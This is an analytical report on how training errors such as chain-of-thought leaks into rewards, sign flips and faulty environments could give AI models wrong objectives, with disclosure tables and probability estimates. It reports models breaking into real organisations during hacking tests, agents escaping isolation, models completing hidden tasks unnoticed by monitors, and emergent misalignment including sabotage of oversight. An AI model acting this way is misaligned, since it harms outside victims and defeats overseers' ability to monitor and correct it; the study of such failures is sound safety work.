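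FrontierMath, a set of math problems written and reviewed by expert mathematicians, shows how much the error rate found depends on how thoroughly people check. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson's *FrontierMath* (2024) reported errors in about one problem in 20, based on second reviews of a random sample. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. A month later, Epoch AI had corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Together, these were more than eight times the share of faulty problems that the sample had suggested. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". Models scored higher on the corrected version, but their ranking stayed similar.

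These rates are only a rough guide to training tasks. Benchmark designers look for difficult problems, which are probably harder to write without errors, and people review benchmarks more carefully than they could review a very large collection of training tasks. However, developers can study many attempts at each training task and remove tasks that produce odd results. Faulty tasks amount to a wrong objective for the whole model only if many of them share the same flaw.

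### What Anthropic found in its training tasks

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) on its model Claude Mythos Preview gives a rare account of faults in real training environments. An environment consists of a task, the setting in which the model attempts it, and the rule that scores the attempt. Before training, Anthropic checks its environments for mismatches between the instructions and the reward, and for reward hacks, which are ways to score well without doing the task properly.

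The check found "numerous" problems, which Anthropic fixed. It missed others, and the model behaved in concerning ways while training on the affected environments. Anthropic has not measured how effective the check is, and does not report the number of problems or environments.

Estimating how many faults remain requires knowing a check's detection rate as well as the number of faults it found. If a check finds 90 faults, 10 remain if it catches 90% of all faults, and 210 remain if it catches 30%. Anthropic could estimate the detection rate by planting known faults and seeing how many the check finds, though planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones.

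The company also checked for environments that might reward a model for seeking power, a more severe kind of error. None scored highly, and staff who read the highest-scoring ones found nothing concerning. A collection of environments can therefore have many faults without any that are known to reward power-seeking.

Both checks could miss an error that no single environment contains. Anthropic notes that examples that each look harmless can together teach the wrong lesson if the collection is unbalanced. At the polite-reply company, every refund in the training data might be the right response to that customer. But if nearly all the angry customers in the data receive refunds, the model may learn to give one to any angry customer, and an auditor who checked the examples one at a time would find no errors.

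## What errors have frontier AI developers disclosed?

Anthropic has not quantified the faults in its training environments, but it and other leading developers have published figures for several specific errors. Because the companies mostly choose what to publish, these accounts are better evidence of what goes wrong than of how often errors occur.

### Reward code that could read a model's reasoning

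Recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers can search this text, called the chain of thought, for signs that a model plans to cheat or deceive. They try not to base training rewards on this text because doing so might teach a model to hide bad intentions without dropping them.

Suppose a model can't find some of the figures for a spreadsheet and invents them. A grader that sees only the spreadsheet gives it 8 out of 10, while a grader that also sees the reasoning, where the model admits inventing the figures, gives it 2. But a model that invents the figures without mentioning it in its reasoning gets 8 from both graders, so training with the second grader teaches the model to leave such admissions out of its reasoning.

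In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (the safety report that accompanies the model) to clarify that it was still avoiding training on the chain of thought. Four months later, in its risk update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that an error had given reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes (attempts at a task). The affected episodes covered operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. The error had also affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. This was an implementation error because the code did something Anthropic had decided against.

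Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, reports in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that this was at least the second error of its kind (CoT stands for chain of thought). A separate error had exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in under 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Training had also exposed the reasoning of Opus 4, in 2025, but Redwood thinks this happened because Anthropic had unclear priorities about whether to avoid it. If Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid it, the exposure did not violate a specification.

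The system card for a later model, Opus 4.7, reported the same technical error in 7.8% of episodes, and Opus 4.8 was affected much less. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic estimated that reasoning had leaked into the reward in at least 2.7% of episodes, according to a news item on the investor site Webull. The company aims to bring this below 0.1% with new controls.

OpenAI made a similar mistake. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that graders, language models that score other models' work, received the model's reasoning in 1.5% of the episodes they scored for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found the error by building a system that detects such leaks automatically and applying it to past training runs.

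### Did the leak change the models?

Anthropic doesn't know whether the error affected how well Mythos Preview can reason without showing it, or keep a secret while it works, but considers it plausible. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a hidden task without alerting a monitor, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time with long reasoning, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Mythos Preview was also much more capable than its predecessors, which could explain the rise even if the error had no effect.

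In the comments on *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, one reader argued that no training against the reasoning would have occurred. In areas such as office work, the reader said, the reward code has to check only whether the model completed the task, so the model's reasoning should not affect the score. Another reader replied that a reward model could easily penalise a model for stating that it intended to cheat, even if the reward model was instructed to judge only task completion.

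Anthropic says that preference models (another term for reward models) saw the reasoning in some cases, which supports the second reader's view, but its account doesn't show how strong the effect was. If nearly all the affected episodes had simple automatic checks, the pressure on the model's reasoning could have been close to zero despite the 8%.

Opus 4.8 can be roughly compared with Opus 4.7, because its training exposed much less of its reasoning. The Opus 4.8 system card reports that this reduction had no significant effect on how often the model completed hidden tasks unnoticed or on how well monitors could follow its reasoning. The two models also differ in other ways, which could easily hide a small effect.

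OpenAI gathered more direct evidence. Graders that saw the reasoning agreed with graders that didn't about as often as two graders without access agreed with each other when their prompts differed slightly. A measure of how useful the model's reasoning is to a monitor also stayed fairly constant over the affected part of training. OpenAI repeated the training of another affected model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and again saw no change in this measure, but it didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

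Redwood's reviewer said this evidence removed about 80% of the extra worry the news had caused. The leak could still have had a small effect on an important behavior. For example, if the model mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes and the grader marks down only those, training might teach the model to stop mentioning it without changing any broader measure. The reviewer thought there was perhaps a 3% chance that the leak had suppressed statements of this kind.

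In that scenario, the share of episodes that matter is 0.1% of 1.5%, or 15 in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.) Even this could be a lot of training. The reviewer guesses that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens, and 15 millionths of that is 150 million tokens.

Redwood criticised Anthropic's procedures more than this leak. Anthropic's safety argument for these models didn't rely much on reading their reasoning, and Redwood thinks the company is more careful with the parts it does rely on. But a developer that can't ensure its training follows the plan may also be wrong about its safety tests. Anthropic partly agrees. It found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing Mythos Preview, and wrote that this standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable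 models.

### What a random audit would have caught

Redwood argued that checking 100 random samples of what the reward code received would probably have revealed the 8% error. If a fraction p of episodes contains a fault, the chance that a random sample of n episodes includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.08 and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 99.98%. Setting the formula equal to 0.95 and solving for n gives the sample needed for a 95% chance:

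n = log 0.05 / log (1 − p)

| Share of episodes with the fault | Example | Chance that 100 samples include one | Sample for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Mythos Preview | 99.98% | 36 |
| 2.7% | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 94% | 110 |
| 1.5% | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 78% | 199 |
| 0.1% | Anthropic's new target | 10% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | Earlier error in Opus 4.6 | 1% | about 30,000 |

The last row is slightly optimistic, since the real share was below 0.01%.

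These numbers are correct only if the auditor samples episodes independently and uniformly at random from the whole run, and recognises the fault whenever it appears. The sample isn't random if the auditor looks only at early training, or at environments that are easy to inspect. Overlooking some faulty episodes matters less when the fault is common. An auditor who overlooks half of them can spot the fault in only 4% of episodes, but still has a 98% chance of catching it in 100 samples. But an auditor who doesn't know that the reasoning should be absent will overlook all of them, and a larger sample won't help. Redwood suspects that a misunderstanding like this may have contributed.

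Auditors can find a rare fault much more easily if they know where to look. The earlier Opus 4.6 error was concentrated near the end of training. If all the faulty episodes fell in the last 1% of the run, they would make up 1% of the episodes there, and an auditor who sampled only from that part would need about 300 episodes for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Redwood also described an automatic test, in which a program changes the reasoning in an episode, leaves everything else alone, and checks whether the reward changes. Developers could run it on every environment before training, which would make rare environments as easy to check as common ones. The test can miss a grader that receives the reasoning if the change doesn't affect the reward in that episode. Developers could also catch that case by putting an unusual string in the reasoning and searching the grader's input for it.

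These checks take little work compared with training a leading model. Redwood estimated that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few person-hours, and that building a process to catch most such errors before training would take a couple of person-weeks. It guessed, without inside knowledge, that many teams had built environments in parallel and nobody had been responsible for checking them all.

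### The nearest thing to a reversal

Another Anthropic disclosure is closer to the GPT-2 sign error. According to Webull, a bug in the training data led Mythos 5 to learn some undesirable behaviours that Anthropic had meant it only to learn to flag. Anthropic caught and fixed the problem during training.

A small mistake could plausibly cause this. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic built some environments in which the transcript already contains a bad action, such as deleting files without permission, and the model earns reward for admitting it and not making things worse. Training should adjust the model only on what comes after the bad action. If a programmer forgets to exclude the bad action, the model also learns to produce it. This is only a guess about what happened with Mythos 5, but a mistake of this kind could cause a partial reversal without a sign error.

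The bug also fits Yudkowsky's warning about storing descriptions of bad outcomes, since a model can learn bad behaviour from data that describes it. It was much narrower than the GPT-2 error, though, because it affected some behaviours and didn't change the rest of the objective.

### Missing data, faulty servers and absent filters

Developers disclosed several other kinds of error in 2025. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 described early versions of the models that followed harmful instructions too readily, partly because the company had accidentally left a dataset out of training. Anthropic restored the data before release. The card itself, published in May, gave wrong results for one of its coding tests, and Anthropic (2025) corrected them in August.

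In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted extremist remarks on the social network X. The company blamed an update that had reactivated outdated instructions for about 16 hours, and said the underlying language model was not at fault. One of the instructions was to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering.

Anthropic's errors that summer were in the software that runs its finished models for users. Its postmortem described three overlapping bugs in August and early September. One sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong type of server at first, and 16% in the worst hour. Another sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. Users complained before the company understood the problem, because its tests didn't detect the decline in quality.

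Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations for dangerous requests, to stop people from getting help with biological weapons. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) mentions a gap in these classifiers that Anthropic failed to notice for eleven months. The Next Web's article *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* apparently describes the same gap. Anthropic fixed it and found no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere.

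### Security tests with a live internet connection

The errors with the clearest harm to outsiders occurred in tests of hacking ability. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were attempting "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must retrieve secret information from a target machine. Each prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One outside partner had built all the exercises.

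Mythos 5 did the most damage. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to the fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and announced three incidents on 30 July. In August, while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, staff came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed. These contained a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further cases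 as serious.

The three incidents announced in July involved six runs, and the fourth added one more. Six out of 141,000 is about one run in 23,500. Seven out of 481 million is about one in 69 million, nearly 3,000 times lower, though the underlying events are almost the same. The second rate is lower mostly because Anthropic's wider search included many transcripts that had nothing to do with hacking. A forecaster would want the number of break-ins per hacking exercise with an open connection, which neither figure provides.

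The configuration error only partly explains the harm. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that the models had also interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it more obvious that the model was on the real internet, it behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been properly isolated.

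Other organisations had similar incidents. Britain's AI Security Institute reported one from its own tests of Mythos 5. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI says it worked out four days later that its agents were probably responsible. In August, an investigation by METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part, although they were supposed to be working in isolation.

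The table lists these disclosures by date, and a dash marks a missing detail.

| Disclosed | Developer | What went wrong | Share or number affected | Time to discovery | How it came to light | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Dataset missing from Claude 4 training | — | Before release | Tests of early versions | Early versions followed harmful instructions |
| July 2025 | xAI | Outdated instructions active in Grok | — | Within 16 hours | Public posts | Extremist remarks |
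| September 2025 | Anthropic | Three bugs in serving software | Up to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests | Several weeks | User complaints | Worse or garbled replies |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Reasoning exposed, Opus 4.6 | Under 0.01% of samples | — | — | Unknown |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Reward code saw reasoning | About 8% of episodes | After at least two earlier models | — | Unknown |
| 2026 | OpenAI | Graders saw reasoning | 1.5% of episodes, GPT-5.4 Thinking | After training | Automatic scan of past runs | None measured |
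| July 2026 | OpenAI | Agents escaped a security evaluation | About 700 agents | About a week | Victim disclosed the attack | Break-in at Hugging Face |
| From July 2026 | Anthropic | Security exercises left online | 7 runs | Up to seven months | Transcript searches | Break-ins at real organisations |
| August 2026 | Anthropic | Reasoning leaked into reward | At least 2.7% of episodes, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | — | — | Unknown |
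| August 2026 | Anthropic | Bioweapon filters off | 133 million chats | Eleven months | — | No evidence of misuse |
| August 2026 | Anthropic | Mythos 5 learned behaviours it should flag | — | During training | — | Some bad behaviour, since fixed |

The withdrawn GPT-4o update is not in the table because it was a specification error.

### How many errors per release?

Anthropic has published enough to attempt to estimate how often training errors occur. It introduced seven models between February and June 2026: Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Reasoning leaked into the reward in all seven. Opus 4.6 also had the earlier, smaller leak, and Mythos 5 also had the data bug. Assuming the larger leaks shared a cause, there were three distinct errors across the seven models.

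| What to count | Count | Rate over seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Models with at least one disclosed error | 7 | 100% |
| Errors, counted again for each model affected | 9 | 1.3 per model |
| Distinct errors | 3 | 0.4 per model |

The seven models behind the 100% in the top row share training code, so they are not independent trials. The top row is a better guide to how often a model is trained with an old error still in place, and the bottom row to how often Anthropic introduces a new one. The bottom figure would rise if the leaks in the later models had separate causes. The top figure would fall to 7 in 11, or 64%, if four other models from 2026 (Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1) turned out to have had no training errors.

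All three rates are probably too low for Anthropic, because they leave out errors that nobody found and errors that the company kept private. If Anthropic finds half of its training errors and publishes half of those, three disclosed errors imply twelve real ones, or 1.7 per model. Its August risk report gives some reason to think its disclosures are incomplete. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to review a draft of the report and published the model's criticisms. According to The Next Web, one was that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and another was that Anthropic had fully redacted an incident the model considered among the most informative. The repeated failures add at least two to the total, but the table excludes them because their exact number isn't given.

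Applying the rates to other developers biases the estimate in the opposite direction. Anthropic is in the calculation because it disclosed so much, and a forecaster who studies only companies with known errors will overestimate how common errors are. Adding companies that publish nothing would not fix this, because recording them as having zero errors would make the most secretive developer look the safest.

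The disclosures also omit the total numbers of training episodes and environments, so a leak affecting 8% of episodes could involve a hundred thousand episodes or a hundred million. Redwood notes that OpenAI regards the scale of its reinforcement learning as commercially sensitive. Outsiders therefore can't calculate errors per episode or per environment, only errors per model, which treats a small update and an enormous training run as equal opportunities for error.

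More thorough checking also raises the number of disclosed errors, as it did when OpenAI scanned its past training runs. An increase in disclosures over the next few years could therefore mean that developers are making more mistakes or only that they have started checking for them.

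## How likely is an error to go unnoticed and cause a catastrophe?

The reasoning leaks at Anthropic affected one model after another without doing any known harm. Several more things have to go wrong before an error can cause a catastrophe, and the probability of each depends on how the others went wrong.

### Five steps

Consider a single project to build an advanced AI system. A wrong objective leads to catastrophe only if all of these happen:

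- E: an error gives the system a wrong objective
- C: the system stays capable despite the error
- S: the error survives testing
- H: the wrong objective points towards severe harm
- N: people cannot correct it in time

The probability is

P(E) × P(C | E) × P(S | E, C) × P(H | E, C, S) × P(N | E, C, S, H)

where the bar means "given". The last factor is the chance that people can't correct the error in time, given that it is a harmful one that has already got past the testers in a capable system.

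The formula is exact, but filling it in with averages, such as the share of all errors that testers miss, is only sure to give the right answer if the steps are independent. Steps are independent if getting through one doesn't change an error's chance of getting through the next.

The table compares two cases, using invented numbers. In the first, all projects are alike. In the second, a fifth of projects are hasty, and their developers make more mistakes, test less and respond more slowly. The average for each step is the same in both cases.

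| Step | All projects alike | Careful projects (80%) | Hasty projects (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error occurs | 20% | 10% | 60% |
| System stays capable | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Error survives testing | 10% | 2.5% | 40% |
| Points towards severe harm | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Not corrected in time | 10% | 2.5% | 40% |
| **Catastrophe** | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 3.2 million | 1 in 2,100 |

If all projects are alike, the answer is 1 in 100,000. If some are hasty, it is

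0.8 × 1/3,200,000 + 0.2 × 1/2,100 ≈ 1/10,400

which is nearly ten times as high. The hasty projects produce 60% of the errors, and 96% of the errors that survive testing. By the last step, almost every remaining error is in a project whose developers are slow to respond.

A stronger link between the steps could change the probability much more. The five averages only show that it is at most 1 in 100, the chance of the rarest step. It would be that high if the other four steps always happened whenever the rarest one did, and zero if testers caught every error that could lead to severe harm.

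Three of the steps also become more likely together as the system becomes more capable. A more capable system is better at pursuing a wrong objective, and it may also be better at getting through tests and resisting correction.

Anirandis, who started the 2020 discussion of sign errors, asked what would happen if one occurred during an arms race. A commenter in *likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* expected no close race, because a project to build safe AGI would have far more resources than all its competitors combined. If that is wrong and competition makes every project rush, the probability in this example rises to 1 in 2,100.

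Splitting an event into more steps also tends to lower the estimate, because people rarely give any step a probability as high as 99%. Ten steps at 50% each multiply to about 1 in 1,000, even if the event is quite likely.

### Would a serious error reveal itself?

The argument that serious errors get noticed depends mainly on the second and third steps. The sceptic in the 2020 discussion expected a reversed system either to learn nothing or to misbehave obviously.

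Many sign errors also break part of a system without reversing its goal. One LessWrong participant compared this to a forum that ranks comments by votes. Reversing the ranking puts the worst comments first, but reversing only the effect of an upvote puts comments that nobody has voted on first, which is odd but not the worst possible order. Some training methods also give a system extra reward for trying new strategies. If a programmer reverses that reward, the system avoids anything new and may never learn much.

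An error of this kind can still be lethal. In another of the participant's examples, a flipped sign leads the system to block updates to its reward model. The system then maximises whatever crude objective it had at that moment. If the system is powerful, this could kill everyone even though its goal was never reversed.

The way a system searches for plans may also limit the damage. Suppose a million plans are possible, but the system has learned to consider only 100 that usually help people. If a bug reverses the scores it gives them, it picks the worst of those 100, not the worst of the million. This protection could disappear if training continued, because the system would learn from the reversed scores to consider different plans.

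Another participant, who thought AGI would more likely than not be modelled on the brain, argued that the effect would depend on when the reversal happened:

- **At the start of training.** The reward also guides what the system pays attention to, so the system would probably not work at all.
- **Once the system is capable.** Its goals would change a few at a time. In the meantime it might shut itself down, email its programmers or hack the source of the reward. Developers could design it to stop and alert them whenever its goals conflict.
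- **Inside the system's own goals.** If the system values useful steps in the same way as final goals, it would come to avoid understanding things or having clever ideas, and so become ineffective.

The participant agreed that none of this was a firm guarantee. GPT-2 was not built like a brain, and it stayed fluent after its reward was reversed.

These arguments are fairly convincing for a complete reversal in a weak system that people are watching, but less convincing when any of those conditions changes. The error may arise after testing, as in Gwern's example of a database setting whose meaning changes while the system is in use. One participant pointed out that companies' careful developers, automated tests and sanity checks all sometimes fail, and a disaster happens when they fail together.

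The error may also affect only rare situations. Suppose the polite-reply company's model is rude only to customers who mention a bereavement, which happens in one conversation in 50,000. A tester who reads 1,000 random conversations has about a 2% chance of seeing a rude reply. If the company handles a million conversations a day, about 20 grieving customers will get rude replies daily. They will complain and the company will fix the problem, but finding an error this way is too late if the first failure does irreversible harm.

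Finally, the system may be able to hide the error. A language model learns a great deal about deception from text before it receives any reward, which weakens the sceptic's point that deception takes time to learn. Mythos Preview's occasional success at hidden tasks shows that it already has some of the skill, though not that it would hide a wrong objective of its own.

One participant disagreed with Anirandis's view that errors after release were the greater worry, because during training a system learns most, has the most computing power, and would first become dangerous. Computing time is also expensive, so companies are unlikely to stop training while their staff sleep.

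### A narrow flaw with broad effects

An error in one part of training can change a model's behaviour in areas that seem unrelated. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests that did not ask for insecure code, each paired with code that contained security holes. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, recount that its answers included telling users to electrocute themselves, suggesting violence as a way to make quick money and calling for the eradication of humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

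*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that in the original study, 6% of answers were misaligned on 48 questions chosen in advance, compared with about 20% on eight questions that Betley's team picked afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. The lower rate is the fairer estimate because its questions weren't picked for their results.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that models trained on secure code did not show the effect, and neither did models trained on insecure code that was requested for teaching. A reviewer who looked only at the code would therefore have missed what made the training data harmful. The teaching result may be less clear-cut, because *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of open models by Dickson in which the teaching version produced less misalignment than the ordinary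 insecure code but still more than no fine-tuning.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI. They also produced it with wrong advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice, which a reviewer would find harder to spot, had a slightly stronger effect than absurdly wrong advice.

One of their experiments resembles a deliberate sign error. They trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning, using graders that rewarded either accurate answers or inaccurate ones. Reversing the sign of an accuracy score would produce something like the grader that rewarded inaccuracy. Nearly all the models learned to earn close to the maximum reward, and many of those rewarded for inaccuracy also became misaligned on unrelated questions. This is evidence against the idea that a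 reversed reward usually makes training fail, at least for a model that is already capable.

The change was not well hidden, however. The models became less coherent as training continued, so the researchers tested earlier versions that had not lost much coherence. Developers who read the models' reasoning could also have noticed that some mentioned playing a "bad boy" or another character.

#### Why it happens, and how often

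Wang and colleagues think that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, including malicious ones. Training on bad answers strengthens a malicious character because that character makes the bad answers more likely, and the model also adopts the character's other behaviour. The researchers found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

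*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) disputes this explanation. It found that questions the original model represented as closer to the training data were more likely to get malicious answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. It also found no single direction of misalignment that carried over from one model to another. If this is right, testers who know where an error occurred can predict roughly where its effects will be worst, but this doesn't help testers who don't know about the error.

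Attempts to repeat the original result have had mixed success. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code, twice each. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were significantly more misaligned after insecure code than after secure code in both runs. Three others were significantly more misaligned in one run. Dickson's study found misalignment rates well under 1%.

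Larger models were more affected in Schreiber and Goldstein's tests (a correlation of 0.67), and both of the consistently affected models have more than 200 billion weights. This trend is discouraging for advanced systems, although it depends heavily on a few very large models. In most of the affected runs, the model had learned nearly all of the coding task before it became misaligned. Stopping training early avoided the misalignment in five of seven cases while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned.

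Early stopping worked much less well for models trained on reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned, and none could keep 90% of its task performance without the misalignment. But the test included questions about safety and harm, so some of the misaligned answers may simply reflect what the models were taught directly.

The results vary partly because of how misalignment is measured. Domingues and colleagues warn that the measured rate depends on the questions, the model that judges the answers and the score at which an answer counts as misaligned. The judging model can also misclassify lost ability as malice. They tested eight models on 13 sets of training data and found that models with similar overall rates could behave badly in quite different ways.

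#### How small can the flaw be?

Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad examples in training sets of 6,000. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was bad, but insecure code had to make up 75% of the coding data. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) found that training on 5% of a set of 5,900 bad examples, or about 295, produced roughly as much misalignment as training on all of them. This does not necessarily mean the threshold is lower, because the 5% is a share of the bad examples, while Wang and colleagues' percentages are shares of a mix of good and bad ones.

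The results probably differ because Paulo and colleagues' models saw only bad advice, while Wang and colleagues' models also saw good examples. A few hundred bad examples can be enough if nothing counteracts them. This suggests that a script that swaps every label is much more dangerous than raters who occasionally choose the wrong reply, even if the raters make more separate mistakes.

The damage also depends on which bad examples are in the training data, so their number is only a rough guide to it. Paulo and colleagues estimated how much each piece of bad career advice contributed to the model's misalignment. Retraining without the most influential fifth lowered the misalignment rate from 45% to about 40%, while retraining without the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%.

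#### What this means for the five steps

Emergent misalignment makes two of the steps look more likely. A model can remain capable despite a flawed objective, and a narrow flaw can lead it towards harm that nobody specified.

These tests are much weaker evidence that such an error would go unnoticed and uncorrected. Betley's team chose the flawed data deliberately, and a few dozen questions were enough to reveal the misalignment. Wang and colleagues removed nearly all the misalignment from one model with about 120 examples of secure code. The models also only answered questions, so a 6% rate of misaligned answers doesn't mean there is a 6% chance that a model will try to hurt someone, let alone succeed.

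Two other results from Wang and colleagues are more worrying, because developers who relied only on the misalignment test would have missed the problem. When only 5% of the data was bad, the models scored zero on the test even though their toxic-persona activity had already increased. A model trained to cheat on real programming tasks also scored zero, but it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

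### Objectives that do less harm when reversed

Since testers may miss a reversal, some writers have looked for objectives that would do less damage if one occurred. In his Arbital article, Yudkowsky considers adding a decoy to the system's objective:

U = V + W

V is human values, and W gives an enormous penalty to something pointless, such as a piece of paper with a particular string of characters on it. Normally the system pursues V and never makes the paper. If a fault reverses U, the system covers the universe in copies of it. This would kill everyone, but it would not be worse than that.

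The invented scores below show where this works. In each column, the system chooses the outcome with the highest score.

| Outcome | Intended: V + W | All reversed: −V − W | Only V reversed: −V + W | Only W reversed: V − W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best future | 10 | −10 | −10 | 10 |
| Fate worse than death | −100 | 100 | 100 | −100 |
| Universe of marked paper | −1,010 | 1,010 | −990 | 990 |

The decoy works if the fault reverses the whole objective. It has no effect if the fault reverses only V, as would happen if V came from a reward model and a programmer had swapped the raters' preferences. If the fault reverses only W, the decoy itself causes the extinction.

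Yudkowsky rejects this simple version for a different reason. Nobody would make the paper except because W mentions it, for example to threaten the system. The easiest way for the system to avoid the paper is therefore to leave W out of its successor. The successor would have only V, so a single sign error would again be enough to make it pursue −V.

As a possible repair, he suggests choosing an event that people don't care about but that would sometimes happen anyway. The system then has a reason to keep W, because a successor without W would let the event happen. The event also has to be easy to prevent, or the system would neglect V. This repair deals with the deletion problem but still gives no protection if only V is reversed.

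#### Two good extremes

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed designing an AI's objective so that both the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring outcomes are good. In his simplest version, one excellent outcome scores 1, another scores −1, and everything else scores 0. The system normally aims for the first, but aims for the second if a fault reverses its objective. Armstrong noted that the proposal depends on assumptions about which gambles between outcomes the system can create.

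In his more practical version, the system maximises XU, where U scores each world from 0 to 1 and X is something trivial that the system can set to 1 or −1, such as the position of a switch. Normally, the system sets X to 1 and makes U as high as it can. If a fault reverses the objective to −XU, the system sets X to −1 and still maximises U.

Multiplying X, U or the whole product by −1 therefore changes only the position of the switch. But the design doesn't protect against a fault that turns U into 1 − U, which swapped preference labels could cause. The best world would then score 0 and the worst 1, so the system would aim for the worst.

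The design might also fail if a reversal happened in the middle of training. If the model had almost stopped trying X = −1 by then, training could push U down before the model rediscovered the switch.

Armstrong later suggested fixing X permanently within seconds of turning the system on. If X were fixed at 1, a later reversal would make the system aim for U = 0. The outcome would be no worse than extinction only if U scored extinction and every worse fate at zero.

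#### Leaving out the worst outcomes

Yudkowsky still prefers to leave the worst outcomes out of the system altogether. This would be possible if an early AGI carried out only limited tasks and avoided side effects its operators hadn't approved. If it learned from human labels, people would label death and anything worse simply as "bad". Unlike the decoy, this approach works wherever in the objective the sign error occurs, though the reversed system could still kill everyone.

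The design has a drawback even when nothing goes wrong. One commenter on the article pointed out that a system forced to choose between extinction and something worse would be indifferent between them. Another commenter doubted that a system could learn what people value without also learning what they want to avoid, since valuing something means preferring it to something else.

Language models make this separation even harder. Developers can leave the worst outcomes out of the reward, but the model's training text already includes descriptions of cruelty and suffering. If Wang and colleagues are right about where the toxic persona comes from, a model can pick up a harmful pattern of behaviour that no rater described. That pattern is far from a complete description of the worst possible future, but it means that reversing a harmless-looking reward could still produce harmful behaviour.

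The worried participant in the 2020 discussion favoured an easier approach, which was for developers to take more care over signs. This person thought an extra hour or so spent reading the code would have prevented the GPT-2 bug. The sceptic replied that the people worrying about sign errors would probably not be the ones writing the code, and that pressing the point on machine-learning researchers might make them take AI risk less seriously.

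## How small a probability can testing support?

A tester at the polite-reply company could read 1,000 random conversations without finding any of the rude replies that grieving customers get. That result would still put an upper limit on how common rude replies are likely to be, and reading more conversations without finding one would lower the limit.

### No failures in n trials

Suppose each trial fails with probability p, regardless of what happens in the others. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which gets smaller as p gets larger. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

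(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n log (1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, log (1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug-safety researchers use it when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. After 1,000 clean conversations, the limit is 3 in 1,000, which is 150 times the rude-reply example's true rate of 1 in 50,000. A limit of one in a million takes about three million clean trials. If one trial fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, so a limit of one in a million takes about 4.7 million trials.

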